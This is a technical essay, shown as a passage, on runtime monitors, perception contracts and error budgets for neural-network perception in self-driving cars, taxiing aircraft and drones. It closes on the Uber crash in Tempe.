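With a score of 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person", the rule is only 0.3 true, which justifies an alarm. With scores of 0.6 and 0.45, it is 0.85 true, although a yes-or-no version with a threshold of 0.5 would count it as broken. In tests on two modern detectors, graded truth helped slightly, and Schwalbe and colleagues report that a single rule uncovered a substantial proportion of the detection errors.

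The rule that any area marked "arm" must lie inside a detected person's box is the most promising of the readable rules for missed people, because it compares two parts of the network that can disagree. It fails when both parts miss the person. If dark clothing at night keeps the earlier layers from extracting any limbs, for example, the "arm" score is low and the rule raises no alarm. False alarms can occur because the inner layers have a coarse grid, which lets the area marked "arm" spill over the edge of the person's box.

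An engineer can test the link between the word and the direction by comparing the marked areas with hand-drawn ones on new pictures. This gives an error rate for each concept, though only for pictures like the labelled ones. The same test works for a concept bottleneck, a network that first computes scores for named concepts and then derives its answer from those scores alone. Someone has to choose and label the concepts before training, so the method doesn't suit a detector that is already trained. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 for "wheel" may encode something other than wheels that the later layers have learned to use.

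Sparse autoencoders learn directions before anyone names them. A second network learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, which may separate features that are in superposition. People then name each direction by looking at the pictures that activate it most, so the name is a guess that has to be tested on other pictures. It may fit the strongest activations but not the weaker ones, and a short name can omit part of what the direction does, as Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions did. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the vector perfectly, and the part it loses might contain the evidence of a pedestrian.

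Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid the labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that already relates images to phrases. They build a map from another network's internal representation to CLIP's, write properties of that network in terms of human concepts, and check them formally. They demonstrated this on an image classifier trained on a small dataset called RIVAL-10. However, the meaning of a concept now depends on CLIP and the map, so if a check fails, the fault may lie in the classifier, the map or CLIP.

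### A photograph in place of a definition

Embedding Temporal Logic, which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't need a word for each condition. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a vector z, called an embedding, and does the same with a reference photograph supplied by the engineer. "Near the obstacle" then becomes:

distance(z, z_obstacle) ≤ ε

Similar scenes should give vectors that are close together. The logic combines conditions such as "not near the obstacle" with "always", "eventually" and "until", so "always not near the obstacle" is a valid rule.

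In one example, the reference photographs show a gripper that has not yet grasped an object, and the rule is that it must not grasp one. Over four steps, the distance from the nearest reference rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth step breaks the rule because its distance exceeds the threshold ε of 0.409, and the image from that step shows the gripper closed on the object.

The monitor's results depend on the distance threshold ε. Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways, both using recordings in which every frame has a label. The first is to pick the value with the best F1 score. The second is conformal prediction. For each recording, they take the largest distance among the frames where the concept is present. With 99 recordings and a permitted error of 10 per cent, they use the 90th smallest of these distances as ε. If a new recording comes from the same source as the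 others, this guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance that the monitor recognises the concept in every frame where it is present.

That protects people when the concept is a danger, such as being near an obstacle. If the concept is the permitted state, as with the open gripper, a larger ε makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm. At ε = 0.45, it would have accepted all four steps. An engineer therefore has to check, for each rule, whether the guarantee protects people.

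The first test used a simulated car moving on a plane, whose true position was known. For simple rules about reaching or avoiding a place, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.85, and the monitor agreed with the truth in over 96 per cent of cases. Agreement can easily be high when the event is rare. If 100 frames in 1,000 show the event, a monitor that misses 17 and raises 12 false alarms still agrees with the truth in 97 per cent of frames. In one of these tests, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

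The other tests used robot arms:

| Task | F1 of Embedding Temporal Logic | F1 of the best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing (simulated) | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Real recordings | 0.813 | 0.390 |

The large gap in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison covered just five episodes and the alternative was a vision-language model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kapoor and colleagues' monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the episodes. In the fifth, the embeddings of different task phases overlapped.

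The outer form of these rules is readable, but the conditions inside them are less readable. Anyone can look at the reference photograph, but the encoder determines whether the gripper, the lighting or the table counts most towards the distance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are not yet fully interpretable. In the tests, they could check the conditions against simulator states and labels, but in operation only the encoder determines whether a condition is met. None of the tests involved traffic, where a distant pedestrian might barely change the embedding of a whole street.

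### Physical distances estimated from images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, May 2026) uses conditions that a safety engineer would recognise, such as the clearance ahead. A network estimates from images a margin for each condition, which measures how far the condition is from being broken and is positive if it holds. To combine conditions, the monitor takes the smallest margin for "and" or "always" and the largest for "or" or "eventually".

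Calibration on recordings with known positions gives an allowance q for estimation errors. Take the rule that the front, left and right have all been clear for the last five time steps. On driving data from Waymo, q for this rule was 1.59. If the estimated margins are 6.0, 1.9 and 2.4, the monitor calculates:

min(6.0, 1.9, 2.4) − 1.59 = 0.31

The result is positive, so it certifies the situation as safe. If the left margin were 1.2, the result would be −0.39 and the verdict would be "uncertain".

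An operator can change the rule without retraining the network, because taking the smallest or largest of several values preserves lower bounds. If each margin is at least as large as its bound, any combination of margins built from these two operations is at least as large as the same combination of bounds. Hoxha and colleagues tried two designs. One estimates the seven current margins and stores them. The other directly estimates the smallest and largest value of each margin over five time windows, 70 numbers in all. The second design did better over long periods. In a simulated crossing where a rule about the last 17 steps always held, it certified the rule 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

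The guarantee is that at a randomly chosen moment, the bound is correct with at least 90 per cent probability. These are the second design's results on the Waymo data for three safety-critical conditions, each of which had to hold for five steps:

| Moments that were truly safe | Moments certified safe | Unsafe moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% |

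In the first row, the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe, yet the guarantee held. The guarantee allows the bound to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and only 4 per cent of all moments were unsafe, so the bound could be wrong in every unsafe moment without violating the guarantee. A 90 per cent guarantee therefore does not mean that the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangers.

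A stronger version of the guarantee covers every moment of a drive at once. Under this version, the monitor certified no unsafe moments in the tests, but the share of moments it certified fell to 52, 4 and 4 per cent for the three individual conditions. It certified almost no moments as meeting all three conditions together, although all three held 34 per cent of the time.

Of the three recent methods, this one has the most readable rules, and their truth doesn't depend on a network, because an instrument can measure distance. The monitor needs such measurements only for training and calibration, so in principle the cars wouldn't need the instrument. The Waymo test doesn't show that this works with a camera, because Hoxha and colleagues drew small bird's-eye pictures of the recorded traffic with the other road users already marked. The test therefore left out the step most in doubt, finding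 the pedestrian in a camera image.

### Describing the conditions in which perception fails

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor whose fuzzy rules describe when a detector is unreliable, without using its activations or its list of objects. They ran a large version of YOLOv5 on driving photos and recorded where it missed something. For each photo, they also noted the weather, type of road, time of day and simple image measurements such as brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm sorted the photos into ten groups, each with a typical example and a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, then the detector is reliable" (or unreliable).

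The two groups found unreliable were city streets on clear nights with very low brightness and contrast, and certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues wrote both as exclusions in a standard format for operating conditions. A certifier can read them and compute the image measurements without a network. The weather and road type came from human annotations, so a car would need another source for those. The words are also less exact than they seem, because most overcast city streets remain permitted. The rule excludes only those near a brightness of 111.2, a contrast of 3.284 and a clearness of 0.48, and few people could recognise one by sight.

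On 2,626 new photos, the published figures correspond to 84 alarms, of which 46 (55 per cent) were justified. Random alarms would be justified 41 per cent of the time, so the rules contain some information. But the detector missed something in 1,088 photos, and the monitor caught only 4 per cent of those. Comparisons with the other monitors in the study are rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40 to 47 per cent.

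Salvi and colleagues also counted the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead, and found only 13. A neural network trained for the same task caught 11 of them but raised false alarms on 77 per cent of the images. The fuzzy monitor raised false alarms on just 3 per cent but caught none of the 13, which all occurred in conditions that its rules classed as reliable. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can improve safety, but they measured no safety gain on these misses.

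## How can a hazard be turned into a requirement on the network?

Most of a detector's errors are harmless. In Salvi and colleagues' test, few of the detector's misses could have caused a collision with a stopped car. A monitor that flagged only the dangerous errors would raise far fewer needless alarms, but to build one, engineers have to work out from the hazard which errors are dangerous.

### An error budget in metres

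Suppose the car in the stopping-distance example has a network that reports a stationary obstacle 35 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, so the true distance could be as short as that without making a collision unavoidable:

error budget = reported distance − stopping distance = 35 − 26.25 = 8.75 metres

The budget shrinks quickly as the speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Tolerable overestimate when the report is 35 m |
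|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 26.25 m | 8.75 m |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 32.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43.3 m | None |

In the last row, the car hits the obstacle even if the report is exact. Underestimates don't cause this kind of collision, but they make the car brake too early.

Anyone can read this requirement on the network. It applies to an output with a physical meaning, a distance in metres, so an engineer can derive the requirement from the brakes' performance and test it with a laser rangefinder.

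### Finding the errors that cause a crash

Real braking systems have gearboxes, several braking modes and more than one sensor, so a single formula may not describe them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use simulation instead. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system violates its specification, here that the distance to the vehicle ahead never reaches zero. Searching every possible camera image is hopeless, so they divide the work:

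1. Simulate the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and record the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a crash.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for images in this region that the real classifier gets wrong, and run the whole simulation with them.

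Outside the region of uncertainty, the classifier's answer doesn't affect whether the car crashes. In the model, radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and the system needed the camera only beyond that. One of the two classifiers examined failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, which was harmless because the radar covered that distance.

For the image search, they varied a picture of a car on a desert road in three ways: the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. The older classifier, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. These are some of the results when it missed a stationary car:

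| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 40 m | Crash |
| 27 mph (43 km/h) | 45 m | Crash |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 56 m | Crash |
| 24 mph (39 km/h) | 35 m | No crash |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 45 m | No crash |
| 28 mph (45 km/h) | 50 m | No crash |

In the 27 mph case, Dreossi and colleagues then moved the stationary car to one side of the road. AlexNet recognised it there and the simulated car stopped in time, so the earlier failure to recognise the stationary car had caused the crash.

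The dangerous combinations of speed and distance do not follow a simple curve. A miss was harmless at 24 mph and 35 metres but caused a crash at 25 mph and 40 metres, even though the car had more room. The example car would stop from 25 mph in 16 metres, so the simulated system must brake much later or more gently than the example car. The region of uncertainty therefore applies only to the vehicle it was computed for, and engineers have to compute it again if they change the brakes or the controller.

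Falsification can find dangerous errors but can't show that none remain. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division of work could support a proof if someone could cover the whole region of uncertainty, but they leave this to future research.

Ferreira and colleagues propose using such regions to collect better data and build specialised monitors for them. One difficulty is that the region depends on the distance to the vehicle, and a monitor has no distance estimate for an object the network has missed. It can, however, use the car's own speed. With a radar that reliably detects everything within 30 metres, the example car can stop for any stationary obstacle at speeds up to about 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Below that speed, a monitor would not need to flag stationary obstacles that the camera misses.

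### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed a way to prove that a system stays safe as long as its perception errors stay within bounds. A perception contract sets these bounds. It is a function M that maps each true state x of the vehicle and its surroundings to the set M(x) of reports the network is allowed to make.

The definition uses three more functions. In environment e, which includes the weather and the light, the network reports h(x, e). The controller g turns a report into an action, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states that the controller can keep the vehicle in if perception is perfect. A contract has to meet two conditions:

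conformance: for every x in R and every permitted e, h(x, e) is in M(x)

correctness: for every x in R and every report y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R

The proof starts with the vehicle in R. By conformance, the network's report is one that the contract permits. By correctness, the controller's response to any permitted report leads to another state in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves R and never becomes unsafe.

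For the example car, suppose that it drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, receives a report ten times a second and brakes to a halt once a report is 30 metres or less. It covers 1.5 metres between reports. If it doesn't brake now, the true distance must be at least 26.25 + 1.5 = 27.75 metres, or it will be too late at the next report. The contract is therefore:

if the true distance is less than 27.75 metres, the report must be 30 metres or less

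Under this contract, the network may miss the obstacle at 60 metres, but it must not miss it in the last report before the car has to brake, even if all its earlier reports were perfect.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) shows how to construct the permitted set for more complicated systems. A program learns the centre of the set from the network's recorded outputs, then analyses the control software to choose a size and shape that keep the system safe. The bounds therefore reflect what the vehicle can tolerate, and the researchers separately measure how well the network's outputs fit them.

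*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses data and the safety requirement together to narrow down the conditions in which a contract works. The paper analyses an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The method can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An engineer could then exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

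The correctness condition concerns the controller and the vehicle's motion, so a computer can often prove it. Conformance concerns the network's response to every possible image, and researchers generally check it by testing. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids relying on tests by modelling how a state produces an image. A program can then calculate bounds that are certain to contain every state the system might reach. This works for geometric changes in benchmark control tasks. For a street, it would require a mathematical model of how every possible pedestrian looks to a camera, which again needs the missing definition.

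### How often may the network break the requirement?

Tests of a real network nearly always find some violations, so engineers also need to know how many they can accept. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from the crash rate that the whole system may have and treat it as a "risk budget", which they divide among hazardous scenarios. For each scenario:

crash rate = rate of the scenario × chance of a hazardous error pattern × chance that the pattern ends in a crash

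In one scenario, a car turns left across oncoming traffic and its network overlooks an approaching car over several images. Suppose at most one such crash is allowed per 100 million drives, one drive in ten includes such a turn, and every such failure causes a crash. The network may then fail this way in at most one of every 10 million turns.

If the pattern consists of five misses in a row and the misses are independent, the permitted miss rate p for a single image follows from:

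p⁵ = 1 / 10,000,000, so p ≈ 0.04

If misses are independent from one image to the next, a network that misses the car in 4 per cent of images would be good enough. But if a network that misses the car once will miss it in all five images, the permitted rate is 1 in 10 million. The correlation between errors can therefore matter more than the error rate, as it can with redundant channels. Salay and colleagues note that errors caused by rain may be independent between images, whereas errors caused by a car's reflective surface will persist. They therefore set separate requirements for conditions such as rain and unusual surfaces.

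The resulting test scores count only hazardous errors, such as vehicles missed within 20 metres, and an assessor can trace each score to a hazard. The argument still depends on a complete list of scenarios. Salay and colleagues mention a US classification that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, but those crashes involved human drivers. An automated car that brakes for objects that aren't there may have accidents that are rare in that record.

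A requirement can also be impractical to test. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives a sample requirement to detect pedestrians on the road within 10 metres, in at most half a second, with a position error of no more than half a metre and at most one miss in a billion. Demonstrating that miss rate directly would mean testing on about three billion pedestrians without a miss, by the statistical rule used for redundant channels.

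### Using a contract without knowing the truth

An engineer can test a contract before the car goes into service because the test recordings include the true distances. In operation, a monitor receives the reported distance of 35 metres but not the true distance, so it can't determine whether the error is 2 metres or 12.

If a second sensor supplied the true distance, the monitor could apply the stopping rule directly to that sensor's measurement, as a geometric monitor does. This would be redundant observation, with the same risk of common-cause failures.

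The alternative is to estimate the error from data. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to map each perceived value to its likely error, which the controller can then allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from Mitra's group, reverses the contract in a similar way. For a report y, it considers every state that could have produced it:

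M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

The controller then assumes that the true state is the riskiest of these states that is still in R. Suppose a report of 35 metres in clear weather can come from true distances between 33 and 36 metres. The example car assumes the obstacle is 33 metres away and drives on. If the same report in fog can come from true distances between 27 and 38 metres, the car assumes 27 metres and brakes.

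The method guarantees safety under three main assumptions:

- With perfect perception, the controller keeps the vehicle in R.
- The set of possible states always contains the true one.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The true state is then never riskier than the state the controller responds to, so the chosen action is also safe for the true state. The third assumption is natural for braking behind another vehicle but less so for steering. Two cars equally far to the left and right of the lane's centre are at similar risk but need to steer in opposite directions.

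In practice, the researchers used a Bayesian neural network to produce the set instead of calculating it from a contract. This kind of network gives a range of answers rather than a single one, and they trained it on 5,000 pairs of reports and true states from a driving simulator. They then tested the correction on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. One perception network detected the vehicle, a second detected the lane, and a simulated depth camera helped supply the distance.

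The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain and in no others. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73 per cent) and increased the average completion time in those 33 by only 2.8 per cent.

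That is a large improvement for a small loss of availability. In the other 12 scenarios, the second assumption failed because the learned set did not always contain the true state. The choice of controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 used the same controller and none used the one that coped best. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The guarantee's main condition therefore failed in about one case in eleven, even in the simulator used to collect the training data.

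Missed objects are a more basic problem. If the network sometimes reports a clear road when a pedestrian is 27 metres ahead, the complete set for "clear road" has to include that pedestrian, and the example car would brake at every report of a clear road. Leaving the pedestrian out of the set would let the car keep driving, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The method can help only if something else, such as a measurement of the fog, shows when such misses are possible.

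### When the output is not a number

When a classifier confuses two traffic signs, engineers can judge the error by what the vehicle does as a result, even though they can't measure it in metres. Salay and colleagues developed classification failure mode and effects analysis for this purpose, adapting a standard method in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and rate the consequences.

In Czarnecki's outline, the list comes from the confusion matrix, a table of true classes against reported ones. For each confusion, engineers compare the vehicle's action with the one it should have taken, and rate both the added risk and the lost progress. The table applies this to an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and cyclists, slows slightly for vehicles and ignores everything else:

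| True object | Report | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Stops | None |
| Pedestrian | Vehicle | Slows slightly | May hit the pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | Background | Drives on | May hit the pedestrian at full speed |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Stops | Delay and a possible rear-end collision |

The analysis also allows a network that can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist to report the broader class "vulnerable road user", which is enough to make the car stop. In a contract, the permitted set for a pedestrian in the car's path is then "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vulnerable road user". A contract therefore doesn't require a numerical output, but without one there is no margin to show how close the network came to violating it.

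The same kind of analysis can rank misread signs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a 60 km/h limit read as 120, which could make a car speed dangerously. A broader answer, such as "speed limit" without the number, is less useful here because the car needs the number to obey the sign. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) arranges the classes that matter for driving in a hierarchy and finds that the distance between two classes is a poor guide to how serious a confusion is. Most confusions between legal categories lead directly to breaking a traffic rule, and only two might just make the car more cautious.

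In operation, the monitor again has access only to the reported class, not the true one, but it can still apply a different threshold to each reported class. A false report of "120" could cause a serious accident, so the monitor could require strong evidence before accepting it. A false report of "30" would usually just slow the car down, so a weaker check might be enough.

A strict threshold does not work for overlooked pedestrians. The dangerous output is "background", which is also the correct answer for nearly every patch of every image, so the threshold would produce constant alarms. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies failure analysis to a pedestrian detector and warns that there may be no effective measure against misses during operation. Engineers would then have to prevent them during design and training.

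## What happens when monitors are built into complete systems?

A monitor's alarm protects people only if the machine responds to it. Ferreira and colleagues found that monitors for neural networks usually just set a flag, and that few studies examine what should happen next. They also cite simulations by Haq and colleagues, in which complete systems had safety violations that tests of the network alone had not revealed. A few projects have put monitors inside a working system, mostly in simulators.

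### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents a demonstration in which a network guides an aircraft along a runway. From camera images, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the four monitors that his company, Collins Aerospace, built around it:

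- The GPS monitor estimates the cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, starting with the best earlier estimate, when GPS and computer vision both fail.
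- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It helps the system return to normal after an intervention.

The inertial monitor can only bridge short gaps, because a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

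The system uses the position estimate with the highest confidence and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command exists because a needless stop blocks the runway. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network more time to improve its estimate. Collins used formal specifications to generate the programs that select the monitor and the command, with a proof that the programs are correct.

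The engineers trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained one version only on morning images, then had it guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Ferreira and colleagues report that the monitors prevented every runway exit that the network would have caused in the simulated test set.

This is an impressive result, but the task suits redundant observation unusually well. The centreline is in a known place, GPS can measure the aircraft's position, and a taxiing aircraft can stop. None of the four monitors checks whether a vehicle is standing on the runway. Cofer asks whether designers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They were able to for a painted line, but that doesn't show they can for pedestrians.

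### Rules with thresholds found by simulation

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a later paper by He, Schumann and Yu, researchers from NASA and Boeing, studies a similar system, whose network also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. They monitor it with R2U2, a tool that checks rules in temporal logic, typically once or ten times a second. Many of the rules' thresholds come from SYSAI, a statistical program that runs repeated simulations and concentrates on the boundary between success and failure.

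Some of these boundaries would have been hard to guess. The network was trained on images taken at nine in the morning and worked well until about one in the afternoon. After that, the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway and the success rate dropped sharply. Dirt on the lens was harmless in most positions but dangerous near the horizon and in a patch by the front wheel, which the network probably uses to find the centreline. The monitor, which detects dirt with conventional image processing, therefore raises an alarm only if the dirt covers a sensitive region.

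*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) extends this approach to 28 rules. One of them allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. Any certifier can read that rule, and checking it requires only a clock. However, it lets the aircraft taxi until 14:30, even though the success rate in the simulations falls after 14:00.

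Rules about the network's outputs are less reassuring. In the earlier study, one example rule raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and another limits the taxi speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves 8.7 metres sideways during the 10-second delay. That is most of the 40 feet (about 12 metres) that the researchers usually allowed for a successful run. The alarm rule also relies on the network's own estimate of the heading error, so it raises no alarm if the aircraft veers off while that estimate stays at zero.

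He and Schumann's system can switch to a second network after an alarm. The main network performs better overall, but the second is less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches when dirt covers one of the main network's weak spots. If neither network is suitable, the system uses a conventional fallback. The earlier study suggests either dead reckoning (estimating the position from speed and direction) or stopping and contacting a remote operator. Another rule keeps the system from switching back and forth too often.

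Switching to the second network keeps the aircraft moving, but the evidence for that network comes from simulations, which cover only conditions someone thought to include. Both studies show how to obtain thresholds, but neither reports how many times the rules kept an aircraft from leaving the runway, so they don't show how much protection the finished monitor gives.

### Choosing where a drone should land

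A drone that loses its navigation over a city may come down on a busy road. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) derived requirements for an emergency landing system from a safety analysis of this hazard. A network labels each part of the camera image, and the system then identifies candidate landing places and selects the one with the lowest hazard score.

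Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, added three monitoring mechanisms to a drone's emergency landing system. According to Ferreira and colleagues' survey, one of them is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random neurons switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Another examines part of the scene at higher resolution, and the third uses a hierarchy of classes. The complete system appeared much safer than the default response to a failure, which is to open a parachute wherever the drone is. The tests used recorded images, some artificially damaged, rather than flights.

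In an emergency, the drone has no mission left to protect, so false alarms can only reduce safety. Suppose the network's first choice of place is unsafe in 5 of 100 emergencies. If a monitor rejects 4 of the 5 unsafe places but also 10 of the 95 safe ones, the drone needs an alternative 14 times.

| What the drone does after an alarm | Chance that this is unsafe | Unsafe landings in 100 |
|---|---|---|
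| No monitor | – | 5 |
| Opens the parachute | 30% | 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 |
| Flies to the next candidate | 10% | 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 |

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the errors makes the drone slightly more dangerous with one fallback and halves the danger with the other. Guerin and colleagues therefore scored their monitor in two ways. They counted the wrong candidates it detected, and they compared the places finally selected with and without it. Only the comparison measured the effect of false alarms.

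### Predicting a crash from the car's own signals

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tests a learned monitor for a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator. Apollo processed simulated sensor data with its own perception software, so real perception errors could occur. The monitor reads Apollo's detected obstacles, predicted trajectories, planned path and control commands from the last ten frames, and calculates the risk of a collision within three seconds. It has only about 35,000 parameters and runs in 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

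They compared it with three alternatives. Time-to-collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 30 metres behind another and approaching at 10 metres per second has three seconds. The safe-distance rules come from Mobileye's 2017 safety model. SelfOracle, an older learned monitor, tries to reconstruct the camera image and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The researchers set each monitor's threshold for the same two false-alarm rates:

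| Scenario | Monitor | Dangerous frames caught at 5% false alarms | Dangerous frames caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, vehicles cutting in | Time-to-collision | 23% | 0% | 0.71 |
| Motorway, vehicles cutting in | Safe distance | 32% | 11% | 0.69 |
| Motorway, vehicles cutting in | SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 0.78 |
| Motorway, vehicles cutting in | EvoEye's monitor | 47% | 18% | 0.87 |
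| Junction without traffic lights | Time-to-collision | 22% | 2% | 0.66 |
| Junction without traffic lights | Safe distance | 27% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Junction without traffic lights | SelfOracle | 53% | 24% | 0.90 |
| Junction without traffic lights | EvoEye's monitor | 76% | 54% | 0.97 |

EvoEye's monitor performs best in every row, and retraining it on simulated scenarios that had exposed its errors raised the motorway figure from 47 to 54 per cent. The table shows that the readable rules predict crashes poorly, but not that they are poor safety rules. The test counts a frame as dangerous only if a collision follows within three seconds, whereas a safe-distance rule is meant to raise an alarm when a car follows too closely, whether or not it crashes. If no collision follows, the test counts that alarm as false.

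Cheng and colleagues also applied the two rules to the positions and speeds that Apollo's perception software reported. Neither rule can respond to a vehicle that Apollo misses, because that vehicle has no time-to-collision. A geometric monitor such as Perception Simplex avoids this problem by measuring obstacles separately, but the study did not test one. The learned monitor also depends on Apollo's perception software. At the junction, a version that used only the perception output did nearly as well as the full one (an F1 of 0.63 against 0.65).

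Even the best monitor raises many false alarms. In the motorway test at the 5 per cent setting, it flagged about 690 of the 1,475 dangerous frames and about 2,700 safe ones. When the researchers required ten warnings in a row, the monitor still warned of 72 per cent of the junction collisions, but only 35 per cent of the motorway collisions.

The simulated car did not act on the warnings, so the study measures how well the monitor predicts collisions but does not test whether it can prevent them. When the researchers required three warnings in a row at the 5 per cent setting, the motorway warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before the collision. Suppose the car from the stopping-distance example approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). It needs 90 metres to stop, a distance it covers in three seconds at that speed. A warning 2.3 seconds ahead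 would reduce the impact speed to about 57 kilometres per hour but would not prevent the crash. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their three-second horizon doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

### What the machine can do after an alarm

A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a drone may be able to land elsewhere. An aircraft on final approach can climb away without having to find the runway, then try again. A car in traffic has no response that is as safe and depends as little on perception.

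| Response | What it depends on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler controller | Another source of information about the surroundings | Only a network can supply that information |
| Use a backup sensor | A sensor that still works in the same conditions | Fog or dirt impairs both sensors |
| Hand over to a person | Someone attentive, with enough time to react | The danger is a second or two away |
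| Stop | A clear stretch of road and no fast traffic behind | A motorway |

Switching to a simpler controller, as in the simplex architecture, works when the learned component only chooses the actions. If the perception network is at fault, the simpler controller also lacks the correct information. The alarm indicates that the network's output is probably wrong, but does not provide the correct output.

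Repairing the input has a similar problem. Software can remove haze or noise from an image, or fill in damaged pixels, but most recent methods are neural networks too. They produce a plausible image, which may show an empty road if haze has completely hidden a pedestrian. Falling back on a broader class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car" or "truck", helps only if the network has detected something.

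Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend that designers also prepare an "eyes closed" strategy, such as slowing down and stopping, for when all sensors fail. How safe this is depends on how recently the car had reliable information. Suppose an alarm reveals that the last two seconds of perception were unreliable. At 15 metres per second, the car has driven 30 metres in that time and needs another 26.25 to stop, so its last reliable observation must have shown about 56 metres of clear road ahead. At 30 metres per second, it must have shown 150 metres. Stopping safely also requires that nobody has stepped into the road since that observation.

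Stopping can also be dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. Why the cars stopped matters for judging the software, but the crashes show why Ferreira and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is a safe default on a fast road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

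The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the fatal Uber crash describes what can happen when designers suppress false alarms. The test car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

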